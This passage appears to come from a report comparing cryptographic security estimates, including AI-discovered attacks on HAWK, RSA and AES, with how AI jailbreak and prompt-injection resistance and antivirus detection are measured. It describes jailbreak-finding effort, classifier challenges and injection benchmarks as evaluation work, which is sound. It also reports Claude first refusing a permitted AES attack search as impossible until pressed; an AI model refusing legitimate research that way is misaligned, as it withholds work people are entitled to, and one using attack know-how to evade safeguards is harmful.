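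The owner keeps such a list secret and publishes a disguised version. For example, multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 41 gives 34, 3, 30, 12. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, someone adds the first, third and fourth numbers and sends 76. The owner multiplies 76 by 29, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and takes the remainder after division by 41. That gives 31, which is easy to split into 2, 9 and 20 using the secret list. An eavesdropper sees only 76 and the published list, which has no obvious pattern.

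Merkle and Hellman described the general knapsack problem as "strongly believed to be computationally difficult to solve", and they had good evidence. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one. For a list of 100 numbers, the best general method needed around 2^50 steps and a huge amount of memory.

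But this evidence concerned the hardest knapsacks, and the system used only disguised easy ones. In 1982 Shamir showed how to find a multiplier and a divisor that turn the public list back into an easy one, in a time that grows only modestly with the length of the list. Merkle paid him the $100 he had offered for breaking the system, then offered $1,000 for breaking a stronger version that repeated the disguise several times. Ernest Brickell won that prize in 1984 by breaking a 40-round version in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer, though the general knapsack problem is still hard.

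### SIKE

SIKE was a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers claimed that breaking the smallest version, SIKEp434, was at least as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimated would take 2^143 gates. Its underlying method dated from 2011, and in eleven years nobody had published an attack on these parameters that took less than exponential time. On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of evaluation.

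On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a SIKEp434 key in about an hour on a single processor core. It broke the largest version, whose benchmark was 2^272 gates, in 21 hours. Larger keys would not have helped, because the attack's running time grew too slowly with key size. The SIKE team declared the scheme insecure.

As with the knapsack, the attack exploited something the designers had added to make the scheme work. SIKE hides a secret path between two elliptic curves, but its users must publish the images of certain points along that path. Castryck and Decru found the path by combining those points with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Finding it without the points remains hard. All the mathematics needed for the break had been in print for 25 years, but the people looking for attacks had not connected it to SIKE.

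### HAWK and half the key strength

A team that includes Leo Ducas designed the HAWK signature scheme to resist quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had reached the third round of a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the scheme had survived two years of expert review, and that cryptographers estimated that recovering a key from HAWK-256, its smallest version, would take 2^64 operations.

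Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview lowered that figure to 2^38. It worked mostly on its own for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, under a researcher who was not a specialist in the field. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's until Mythos did. One of its agents had rejected the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

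*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that a key can be recovered by finding shortest vectors in a lattice of about half the original dimension. The computation needed to find shortest vectors grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the number of bits of security.

Halving the number of operations an attack needs removes only one bit of security, while halving the number of bits reduces the operations to their square root.

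| Security | Operations | Time at a billion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 63 bits (half the operations) | 9.2 × 10^18 | 292 years |
| 38 bits (HAWK-256 after the attack) | 2.7 × 10^11 | 4.6 minutes |
| 32 bits (half the bits) | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4 seconds |

HAWK-256 therefore lost 26 bits of security, a 67-million-fold reduction in the attacker's work. The larger versions remain impractical to attack because the work required still grows exponentially. HAWK's designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key size, but small keys were one of the scheme's main attractions. They withdrew HAWK on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026).

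This claim was easy to refute once someone had the attack because, as *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* points out, anyone can run the code against the weaker version and see whether it recovers the key. Other attacks require more trust. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) describe one that would be far more damaging because it runs in polynomial time, so larger keys would add relatively little to the attacker's work. But it depends on four unproven assumptions about numbers, whereas Straznickas and Weis's reduction needs none.

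### What AI did to RSA estimates in autumn 2026

Claude also helped set a factoring record. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported that Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. Scientific American quoted Emmanuel Thomé, a researcher who had helped factor the previous record number, as calling the feat "certainly feasible". The factors of the 896-bit RSA-896, which Weis found with Claude, followed sixteen days later (*RSA-896*, 2026).

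*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a summary in Japanese, adds that the calculation ran on up to 2,048 GPUs when they weren't needed for more urgent work, and that the underlying algorithm did not get faster.

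Taken at face value, the standard cost formula for that algorithm, the number field sieve, implies that a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896 and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times as hard. The 2,048 GPUs would then need about five months for the first and 500 million years for the second. These are rough extrapolations, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) likewise concludes that 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach of ordinary computers.

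In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed for two kinds of attack on 1,024-bit RSA keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that one attack forges signatures, the other factors keys, and 2,048-bit keys remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, put the reduction at a factor of 3.5, or 1.8 bits. According to that headline, one forgery takes four billion queries, so forging a signature depends on how many queries an attacker can make as well as on their computing power.

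The attacker's goal also matters for RSA. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Estimates of the computation needed for factoring can't account for the technique, because the forger never factors anything.

Later that month, a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces it to six AI-written papers from Google. The papers proved the running time of the number field sieve without the unproven assumptions that earlier analyses had needed. This strengthens the basis for estimates of how much computation factoring requires, but does not change the recommended key lengths.

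Another likely source of the excitement was a real result that had nothing to do with RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, one of them describing a new attack for quantum computers on the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As these standards' structured components get larger, the computation the attack requires grows much more slowly than cryptographers had thought possible. At the sizes in use, however, it requires vastly more computation than older attacks. CIRG, a group of cryptographers that reviews such reports, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest keys.

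On December 2, the US agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA said that AI companies' discoveries affect the security of some cryptography in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to move quickly to newer algorithms.

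### What a security proof adds and where it stops

Many modern schemes come with a security proof, usually a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a well-known hard problem, such as factoring. Analysts then don't have to imagine every possible attack, because years of failure to solve the hard problem are evidence for the scheme's security.

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that such proofs promise less than their name suggests. One problem is that the reduction can be loose. For a common way of signing with RSA, an early proof turns a forger into a solver for the underlying RSA problem, but the solver's work equals the forger's work multiplied by the number of hashes (short fingerprints of messages) the forger computes. Suppose the RSA problem takes 2^112 operations, the usual estimate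 for a 2,048-bit key. A forger who computed 2^56 hashes and did little else would give a solver that takes 2^56 × 2^56 = 2^112 operations, which is consistent with that estimate. The proof therefore can't rule out a forgery that takes 2^56 operations, about two years' work for a computer that does a billion a second, although nobody knows of such an attack.

Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, and argued that it resisted a strong type of attacker. Victor Shoup showed in 2001 that the argument had a gap. Other cryptographers then repaired the argument for RSA, with a looser security reduction.

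A correct theorem may not apply to a scheme as implemented. HAWK's specification cited a published analysis to claim that the scheme has certain extra security properties "as is". *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refutes this claim. The properties must hold even against an attacker who registers a public key of their own making, but HAWK's reference software hardly checks whether a key is valid.

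The hard problem itself may turn out to be easier than people thought. CIRG mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve, and that this led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices.

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, responded to Koblitz and Menezes in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He argued that their critique was philosophically flawed and misunderstood what theoretical research in cryptography had achieved. His side has a good case. Shoup could find the gap in OAEP because the claim was precise enough to check, and Dao could refute HAWK's claim because the specification named an exact property. Even a loose reduction shows that an attack that needs little computation must exploit the looseness, break the assumption or fall outside the security definition. But Koblitz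 and Menezes are right that this doesn't justify treating the number of bits of security in a proof as a guarantee.

### When failed attacks are evidence

Many designs do hold up. NIST adopted AES in 2001 after a public competition, and cryptographers have attacked it ever since. Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the best-known key-recovery attack on the full 128-bit version in 2011. It takes about 2^126 operations, which is less than four times faster than trying every key.

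Mythos found a better attack on a weakened version of AES that has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks of its kind, a far larger improvement than OpenAI's sixfold one, but it has no practical effect. The earlier work it builds on assumes that the attacker can get 2^105 chosen messages encrypted, which would take over a quadrillion years at a billion messages per second.

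Failed attempts to break a scheme are evidence that it is secure, because a capable analyst would probably have found an easy flaw. Suppose a scheme has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and any one team would find it 30% of the time. If ten teams fail independently, the chance that the flaw exists drops to about 3%. If all ten try the same ideas, their failures may be worth little more than one team's failure, which lowers the chance only to 41%. HAWK's two years of review therefore seem weaker as evidence, since the reviewers had all missed the same symmetry.

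A cipher's strong reputation can also discourage attempts to break it. Claude at first refused to look for a better attack on AES on the grounds that the task was impossible, and found one only after a researcher pressed it to search for new ideas. Less famous designs get less attention from the start. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though the full cipher remains unbroken.

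An AI's failure to find an attack can also be evidence of security. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG treats this, along with Anthropic's theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattice systems are secure. It also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each, because a failed attack is hard to interpret without those details.

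### Expert time as a measure of AI security

One can also express an AI model's resistance to attack in bits. GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about once in 2,000 queries, which corresponds to 11 bits if every query is equally likely to succeed. A sixfold reduction in attack success adds 2.6 bits. These bits aren't directly comparable with those of AES, because a query to a large model takes far more computation than one operation in a cipher, and a developer can block users who send too many queries. But they show how much a better attack could undo, since Mythos's attack on HAWK-256 removed ten times as many bits as a sixfold reduction adds.

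The UK AI Security Institute has measured attackers' effort more directly, by recording how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on the first and more than 7 hours on the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. This is useful evidence of progress because the experts could adapt to each model's safeguards. But the absolute cost is still low, having risen from about $33 to $1,400 if an expert's time is priced at $200 an hour.

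Expert time measures the effort needed to discover an attack, whereas a cipher's work factor measures the computation needed to run one. Cryptographers assume that the method is already public and that the attacker must repeat the computation for each new key. With a jailbreak, most of the effort may be needed only once. If the prompt that took 7 hours to find keeps working, the next person can copy it in seconds. The closest equivalent to those 7 hours in cryptography is the $100,000 that Anthropic spent discovering the HAWK attack, after which anyone could recover a HAWK-256 key with 2^38 operations.

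The ratio of attack times also depends on the best method known for each model. Experts took seven hours to break the later model and 10 minutes to break the earlier one with the methods they had, but the fastest possible attack on either may take much less time. If someone finds a technique that breaks the earlier model in 5 minutes and the later one in 20, the ratio falls from about 40 to 4, although neither model has changed. If the technique speeds up only attacks on the earlier model, the ratio rises. The true ratio could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one.

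According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, researchers estimated in 2012 that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take a quantum computer with a billion qubits, its basic units of memory. By 2019, better methods of attack had lowered the estimate to 20 million, a fiftieth as many, for the same key and with the same assumptions about the hardware.

A long, unsuccessful search for attacks can quickly lose its value as evidence of security. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its jailbreak classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. It then opened a revised version to the public for about a week as a challenge with eight levels. After about 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, four had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The revised version refused far fewer harmless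 requests than the prototype, so this doesn't refute the first result, but it shows that the first 3,000 hours established little about the security of the revised version.

Cryptographers can respond to a better attack by lengthening the key, as RSA's users did, and they can estimate in advance how much security each extra bit will add. AI developers have no equivalent, because a language model has no secret key that separates its owner's instructions from an attacker's and has to tell them apart by their content and context. Each new model also has a shorter record of failed attacks. Researchers have been trying to break essentially the same AES for 25 years, but a model that developers replace after a few months may be gone before anyone has studied it thoroughly. Attackers have also often defeated published defences by adapting to them.

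AI developers can still make claims in the form cryptographers use. For example, a developer could state that ten experienced testers, with a full description of the safeguards and unlimited queries, each spent 100 hours trying to make an agent send a private file to an outsider, and that none succeeded. If a skilled independent tester then succeeded in 5 hours, that would show that the 1,000 hours of testing had missed a quick attack. A sixfold reduction on an unpublished benchmark gives independent testers no comparable claim to test.

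## How malware detection rates were framed and overturned

Antivirus testers measure security much as AI developers do. They run malicious programs against a product and report the share it stops. Long before prompt injection existed, security companies were arguing about what these detection rates leave out.

### What "99% detected" means

For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the independent laboratory AV-Comparatives ran 10,000 malicious files against 20 consumer antivirus products. It chose recent and widespread files using telemetry, the data that security software sends back from customers' computers, and grouped close variants so that no single piece of malware would dominate the set. It stopped collecting files at the start of February and began testing at the start of March with every product fully updated, so each maker had about a month or more to learn about every file.

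Each product scanned the files offline, then online with access to its maker's databases. The testers ran any file that the scans had missed. A product failed this last stage if the malware changed the system and the product didn't undo every change within a set time. The table shows the share of files that five of the products missed at each stage, and how often they flagged harmless software.

| Product | Missed by offline scan | Missed by online scan | Missed after running | False alarms |
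|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 7.9% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 10.8% | 1.9% | 0.07% | 3 |
| Panda | 43.9% | 11.8% | 0.83% | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.91% | 8 |

All 20 products stopped at least 99% of the files by the last stage, so every maker could advertise "99% protection". But the weakest product let through 91 files and the strongest only 2. The ratio of missed files between two products also depends on the stage. Trend Micro missed 1.3 times as many files as Microsoft in the offline scan, 3.5 times as many in the online scan and 13 times as many after the testers ran the files.

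F-Secure let through the fewest files but received a lower award than Microsoft because it raised more false alarms. AV-Comparatives explains in *Details of False Alarms* (2026) that a product can easily get a high detection score if its rules are loose enough to flag harmless files too. The laboratory allows up to 10 false alarms before lowering a product's award, and counts several alarms about one application as one. It also estimates how many people use each wrongly flagged program, but ignores this in the rating because a rule that misfires on a rare program today could misfire on a popular one later. AV-Comparatives doesn't state how many harmless files it used, so readers can rank the products by false alarms but can't calculate a false alarm rate or the share of a customer's alarms that would be real.

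A claim of "99% detected" means that a product flagged 99% of the files one laboratory chose, counting each file once regardless of how many people it reached. The figure does not measure detection of files that appeared after the laboratory stopped collecting.

### Known malware and new malware

AV-Comparatives also tests newer threats by visiting live malicious websites. According to its *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, the testers update every product before each test case and send all the test computers to the same address at once. If a product asks the user what to do, they always choose to let the program run. They check for false alarms on about 1,000 popular domains and 100 applications.

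AV-Comparatives examines tens of thousands of malicious addresses a year and discards many of them, including duplicates, sites that disappear and attacks that don't work on an up-to-date computer. Its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) used 200 cases. Discarding attacks that can't work makes the test harder, because products get no credit for attacks that would have failed anyway. Defenses do get that credit on many AI benchmarks, including AgentDojo, whose fixed attacks failed against GPT-5 Mini even when it had no defense.

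AV-Comparatives warns that a score of 100% shows only that a product blocked the samples in the test. A product that blocks all 200 cases in a test could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

A stricter design uses only malware that is newer than the product. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) froze every product as of March 7, then ran 1,200 widespread samples that first appeared shortly afterwards. No maker could have written a rule for a particular sample, so products had to recognise the malware by its general features or behaviour. Virus Bulletin's *VB RAP testing* (2009) introduced a related design that sorts samples by when they first appeared relative to the product submission deadline.

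The gap between the freeze and the new samples affects the score. *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (AV-Comparatives, 2012) reports that detection rates rose above those of earlier tests when the laboratory shortened the gap to about one day and allowed only one sample per variant. The laboratory adjusted its awards to account for the higher rates. Someone who compared the two years' rates without knowing about the changes to the test would have credited the products with an improvement that came at least partly from those changes.

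Testing frozen products is also a little unfair to their makers, because customers' copies receive updates many times a day and can consult online databases. A retrospective test measures how well a product handles new malware before its maker reacts, while a test on month-old samples mostly measures how thoroughly the maker reacted. The latest retrospective test on AV-Comparatives' own list, *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*, dates from 2015.

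### Samples supplied by the vendor

In late 2016, an engineer at a large company was comparing security products before a purchase. Cylance, which sold antivirus software based on machine learning, gave the engineer 48 files to test with. Sean Gallagher of Ars Technica reported the results in April 2017, in an article that Low (2017) reposted as *Lawyers, Malware and Money*. According to Slashdot's summary, *Cylance Accused of Distributing Fake Malware Samples To Customers To Close Deals*, Cylance's product flagged all 48 files as malicious and its competitors flagged most of them. The engineer then examined the files and found that seven weren't malware.

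If the engineer was right, a perfect product would have flagged only the 41 malicious files, not the other seven, and scored 85%. A program that flagged every file without examining it would have scored 100%. The comparison counted false alarms as successes, so a competitor could lose points for correctly leaving a harmless file unflagged.

The incident doesn't prove that Cylance set out to deceive anyone. TechSpective's *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (2017) argued that the industry's ways of comparing products have problems, but that Cylance didn't cause them and wasn't the only vendor to have them. A vendor that picks samples its own product catches will tend to beat its rivals on them, even if it doesn't mean to mislead. For the same reason, a benchmark made of one AI model's failures makes another model look better than it is.

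Vendors can also control a test through product settings and licences. iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating* reported that Sophos, a competitor, had accused Cylance of switching off default protections in rival products when comparing them with its own. Sophos ran its own comparison and posted a video. According to Sophos' *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016), Cylance then threatened the reseller that had provided access to Cylance's product, and Sophos took the video down at the reseller's request. Sophos also had a product to sell, so its test was no more independent than Cylance's. Customers got better evidence from outside laboratories. In AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas' *Product Comparative Test* (2016), one laboratory tested products against web threats and the other tested them against exploits, and a peer review followed.

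A more serious problem emerged two years later. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that researchers had found a general way to bypass the product's machine-learning model. With simple changes, they could make most known malicious files pass as harmless. The flaw affected versions from before July 21, 2019.

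The malware in this case was old and well known, so a test on samples newer than the product might not have revealed the weakness. Finding it required someone to study this particular product and modify the files to evade it. The discovery would not have changed the product's detection rate on unmodified files, which could have been close to 100% both before and after.

### Microsoft's reply to AV-TEST

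bit-tech's *Microsoft Security Essentials fails AV-TEST again* (2013) reported that in January 2013, Microsoft's antivirus products failed to earn certification from AV-TEST, a German laboratory, for the second time in a row. They had detected 72% of the brand-new malware in the test. Microsoft objected that this figure came from only 100 samples, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Fails Antivirus Certification Test Again, Challenges the Results*. Even with that sample size, 72 detections out of 100 put the true rate between about 62% and 81%, and 81% would still not be a good score.

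Microsoft based its main argument on its customer data. SiliconANGLE (2013) quotes Joe Blackbird of the company's malware centre, who wrote that the samples missed in the test had affected 0.0033% of customers, and that 94% of those samples had affected none. Blackbird added that Microsoft sets its priorities by the effect on customers, while AV-TEST counts samples.

This is a good argument against reading 72% as the share of attacks on its customers that Microsoft stopped. A sample that never reaches anyone does no harm, so a test that counts it equally with one that caused a worldwide outbreak measures risk poorly. Tony Lee, also of Microsoft, had argued in 2010 that such tests push vendors to work on malware of little practical importance and to accept more false alarms.

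But the figure of 0.0033% covers only the samples in the test, and new malware often comes in a vast number of versions that each reach very few people. Suppose a million new malicious files each reach 10 different people among 100 million customers, and the product misses 28% of the files. It then fails to protect 2.8 million people, or 2.8% of customers. A laboratory that tests 100 of these files will find 28 misses, which reached 280 people. The company could accurately report that the missed samples affected only 0.00028% of customers, although 2.8% were infected.

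Microsoft also left out the samples its products caught. If 94% of those had affected no customers either, the missed samples were no rarer than the rest, and weighting by customers would hardly change the score. To show that the test was misleading, Microsoft needed the weighted detection rate, the share of all customers' encounters with malware that its products stopped. It also needed the same rate for its competitors, whose missed samples may have been just as rare.

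Microsoft's scores later improved, but it kept making a similar argument. In a 2020 report on its test results, which included perfect scores for performance and usability, Microsoft wrote that antivirus tests don't necessarily reflect how attacks work in practice.

### Realistic dates and proportions

By the late 2010s, published results for academic malware classifiers suggested that the problem was nearly solved. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this success came from how researchers had arranged their data.

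These studies usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Published scores for Android malware classifiers had reached 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which about 10% were malware. They chose this proportion because estimates of the real share ranged from 6% to 18.8%. They tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, under different conditions.

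| Training and test data | Share of malware in both | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split of all three years | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

With a random split, a classifier trains on some apps that are newer than the test apps. Malware also comes in families of close variants, so a random split nearly always puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. In real use, new families keep appearing. Training only on apps older than the test apps cut DREBIN's score from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32.

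A malware classifier's precision, and therefore its F1 score, depends on the proportion of apps that are malware. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 90% of the apps are malware, its precision is 99% and its F1 score is 0.89. If only 10% are malware, the same classifier has a precision of 64% and an F1 score of 0.71.

When 90% of apps are malware, a program that flags every app gets an F1 score of 0.95. The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 in the table's third row are therefore about as good as flagging everything. At 10% malware, the same program would score 0.18.

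Correcting these errors also changed which classifier looked best. Of the three classifiers the team compared, MaMaDroid had the highest published score. Under realistic conditions it scored lowest, at 0.32, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.64 for a deep-learning system.

Pendlebury and colleagues trained each classifier once and tested it on two years of later apps. This is harsher than commercial practice, where makers keep updating their products. However, an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. In one respect, the choice of data made the test easier. The team labelled an app harmless if no antivirus product flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and left out everything in between. This excluded about 13% of the apps in the source collection, which are probably among the hardest to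 classify.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 partly resemble the random split, because GPT-Red supplied attacks for both training and testing, much as one malware family can appear in both halves of a data set. OpenAI held some attacks and environments out of training, but it could not test the model on attacks that people would invent after its release, which correspond to the apps from 2015 and 2016.

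### Antivirus products on people's own computers

*Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) reports a study, modelled on a clinical trial, of whether laboratory scores carry over to ordinary use. The researchers sold identical laptops to 50 people at a reduced price, installed Trend Micro's antivirus software on all of them, and observed four months of normal use from November 2011. Every month the participants brought in their laptops, and the researchers searched them for malware that the software had missed.

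The software detected 95 distinct threats on 19 laptops, and the researchers found 20 more that it had missed on 10 laptops. It therefore detected 95 of 115 known threats, or 83%. Two commercial laboratories had rated Trend Micro at 98% and 99% in the same period. At those rates, it would have missed only one or two of the 115 threats.

Part of the gap comes from what counts as a threat. Twelve of the 20 misses were unwanted software, such as toolbars that people had installed without realising it, and laboratories often leave such cases out. Without them, the detection rate rises to 92%, but the miss rate of about 8% is still above the laboratories' 1% to 2%. The 95% interval for that miss rate is roughly 3% to 15% if we treat the threats as independent, but one participant accounted for 28 of the 95 detections, so the true uncertainty is larger. Some malware could also have evaded both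 the antivirus software and the researchers' own tools, in which case even 83% would be too high.

The trial tested a single product, whose maker helped pay for the study, and had no unprotected group. It can't show how many infections the software prevented, or whether a product with a better laboratory score would have prevented more.

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues cite a larger comparison of protected and unprotected computers. In 2009 the security company SurfRight reported on 107,435 people who had scanned their machines over 55 days. It found infections on 32% of the machines with antivirus protection and 46% of those without. The infection rate was therefore about 30% lower on protected machines, a much smaller reduction than detection rates in the high nineties would suggest. But people often run an extra scan because they suspect an infection, so a protected machine whose software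 had worked well was less likely to be in the sample.

In the trial, people's exposure to malware depended heavily on how they used their computers. Seven of the nine participants with high computer expertise encountered malware, blocked or not, compared with 16 of the other 41. The experts may have taken more risks, but there were so few of them that the size of the effect is very uncertain. File sharing between users was even more strongly associated with attacks. If a company's most capable staff give AI agents the most adventurous work, they could also face more attacks than their colleagues.

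In a much larger study, Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, who included two people then or formerly at Microsoft, compared antivirus products in 2016 using data from Windows security tools on billions of machines. The products' ranking changed with users' age, gender and socio-economic status. No single laboratory ranking can predict infections for everyone if the best product differs between groups.

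Laboratory scores can still identify weak products, since one that misses 40% of common malware in a test is unlikely to do well in use. But these studies suggest that small differences between scores near 100% are poor predictors of who will get infected, because differences in the malware people encounter can easily outweigh them.

### How testers have changed their samples

Testers have tried for decades to keep their samples close to the malware people encounter. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues describe two shared lists. The WildList, started in 1993, contained malware that security professionals had seen in circulation, but its organisers updated it only once a month. In 2013 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) created a list that shows threats as they appear.

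In 2026 AV-Comparatives changed how it sets the size of its test set. It now starts with slightly more than 10,000 samples and removes some that every product detected, oldest first, until 10,000 remain. This raises the failure rates slightly but does not change the ratios between products. For example, if the laboratory starts with 11,000 samples and one product misses 91 while another misses 7, their failure rates rise from 0.83% and 0.06% to 0.91% and 0.07%, but the first product still misses 13 times as many. The ratios could change if the laboratory chose which samples to remove based on only one product's results.

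AMTSO also keeps a public record of tests. Its entry for the laboratory's spring test, *AV-Comparatives* (2026), lists the vendors whose products took part, which makes it easier to notice if a vendor's result is later missing from the published comparison.

### What prompt injection testers have

Prompt injection also has independent testers. The 2025 competition, which covered 13 models, is the closest equivalent to a laboratory's comparison of 20 antivirus products. But many of the published figures come from developers, who choose which models and settings to report.

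Dated attacks exist as well. Gray Swan's benchmark comes from a known quarter, so testers can tell whether a model is older or newer than the attacks, which makes a retrospective test possible. Model weights stay fixed after release, so testers would only need to freeze any safeguards that the developer updates separately.

The biggest gap is in large-scale customer data. Microsoft's removal tool runs on computers with many different antivirus products, so researchers could compare how those products performed in use. Each AI developer sees only its own customers' sessions, and outsiders can't check them. A developer could still make Microsoft's 2013 argument by reporting that few customers had encountered the attacks its model failed to resist. Readers would then need to know how many customers had encountered other successful attacks.

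Choosing samples by how common they are would also work badly at present. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found online tried to steal data, so a test that followed those proportions would contain less than one theft attempt per 1,000 attacks. A model that fell for every theft attempt but resisted every other attack would still score 99.9%. Weighting attacks by the harm they could do would help, but testers would have to estimate that harm.

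### Where the comparison fails

Malware testers can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch what it does. They still disagree about borderline cases such as toolbars, but most malware does something that its victim clearly wouldn't want. Whether a text is a prompt injection depends more on context. An instruction to approve an invoice is legitimate in a message from the user's manager and an attack in a message from a stranger, even if the words are identical. Testers need harmless examples to count false alarms, and this dependence on context makes harmless texts much harder to collect than clean files.

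A malware file tends to behave much the same way each time, so testers can count it once. But the same prompt injection can work on one run and fail on the next, and a change in the user's task can decide the outcome. Testers therefore have to repeat an injection many times and in several settings to learn how dangerous it is.

Antivirus software is separate from the programs it protects, so a customer can replace it without changing anything else. An AI model's resistance to attacks is part of the same model that does the user's work, so a company can get a more robust model's resistance only by switching to that model, which may be worse at the job.

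AV-Comparatives notes that attackers can't adapt quickly to new detection rules when an antivirus maker keeps part of the protection on its own servers. Makers can also change those rules within hours of a new outbreak. AI developers can update their classifiers quickly too, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report on Fable 5. But a weakness in the model itself may last until the next training run, and anyone with an account can keep looking for it in the meantime.
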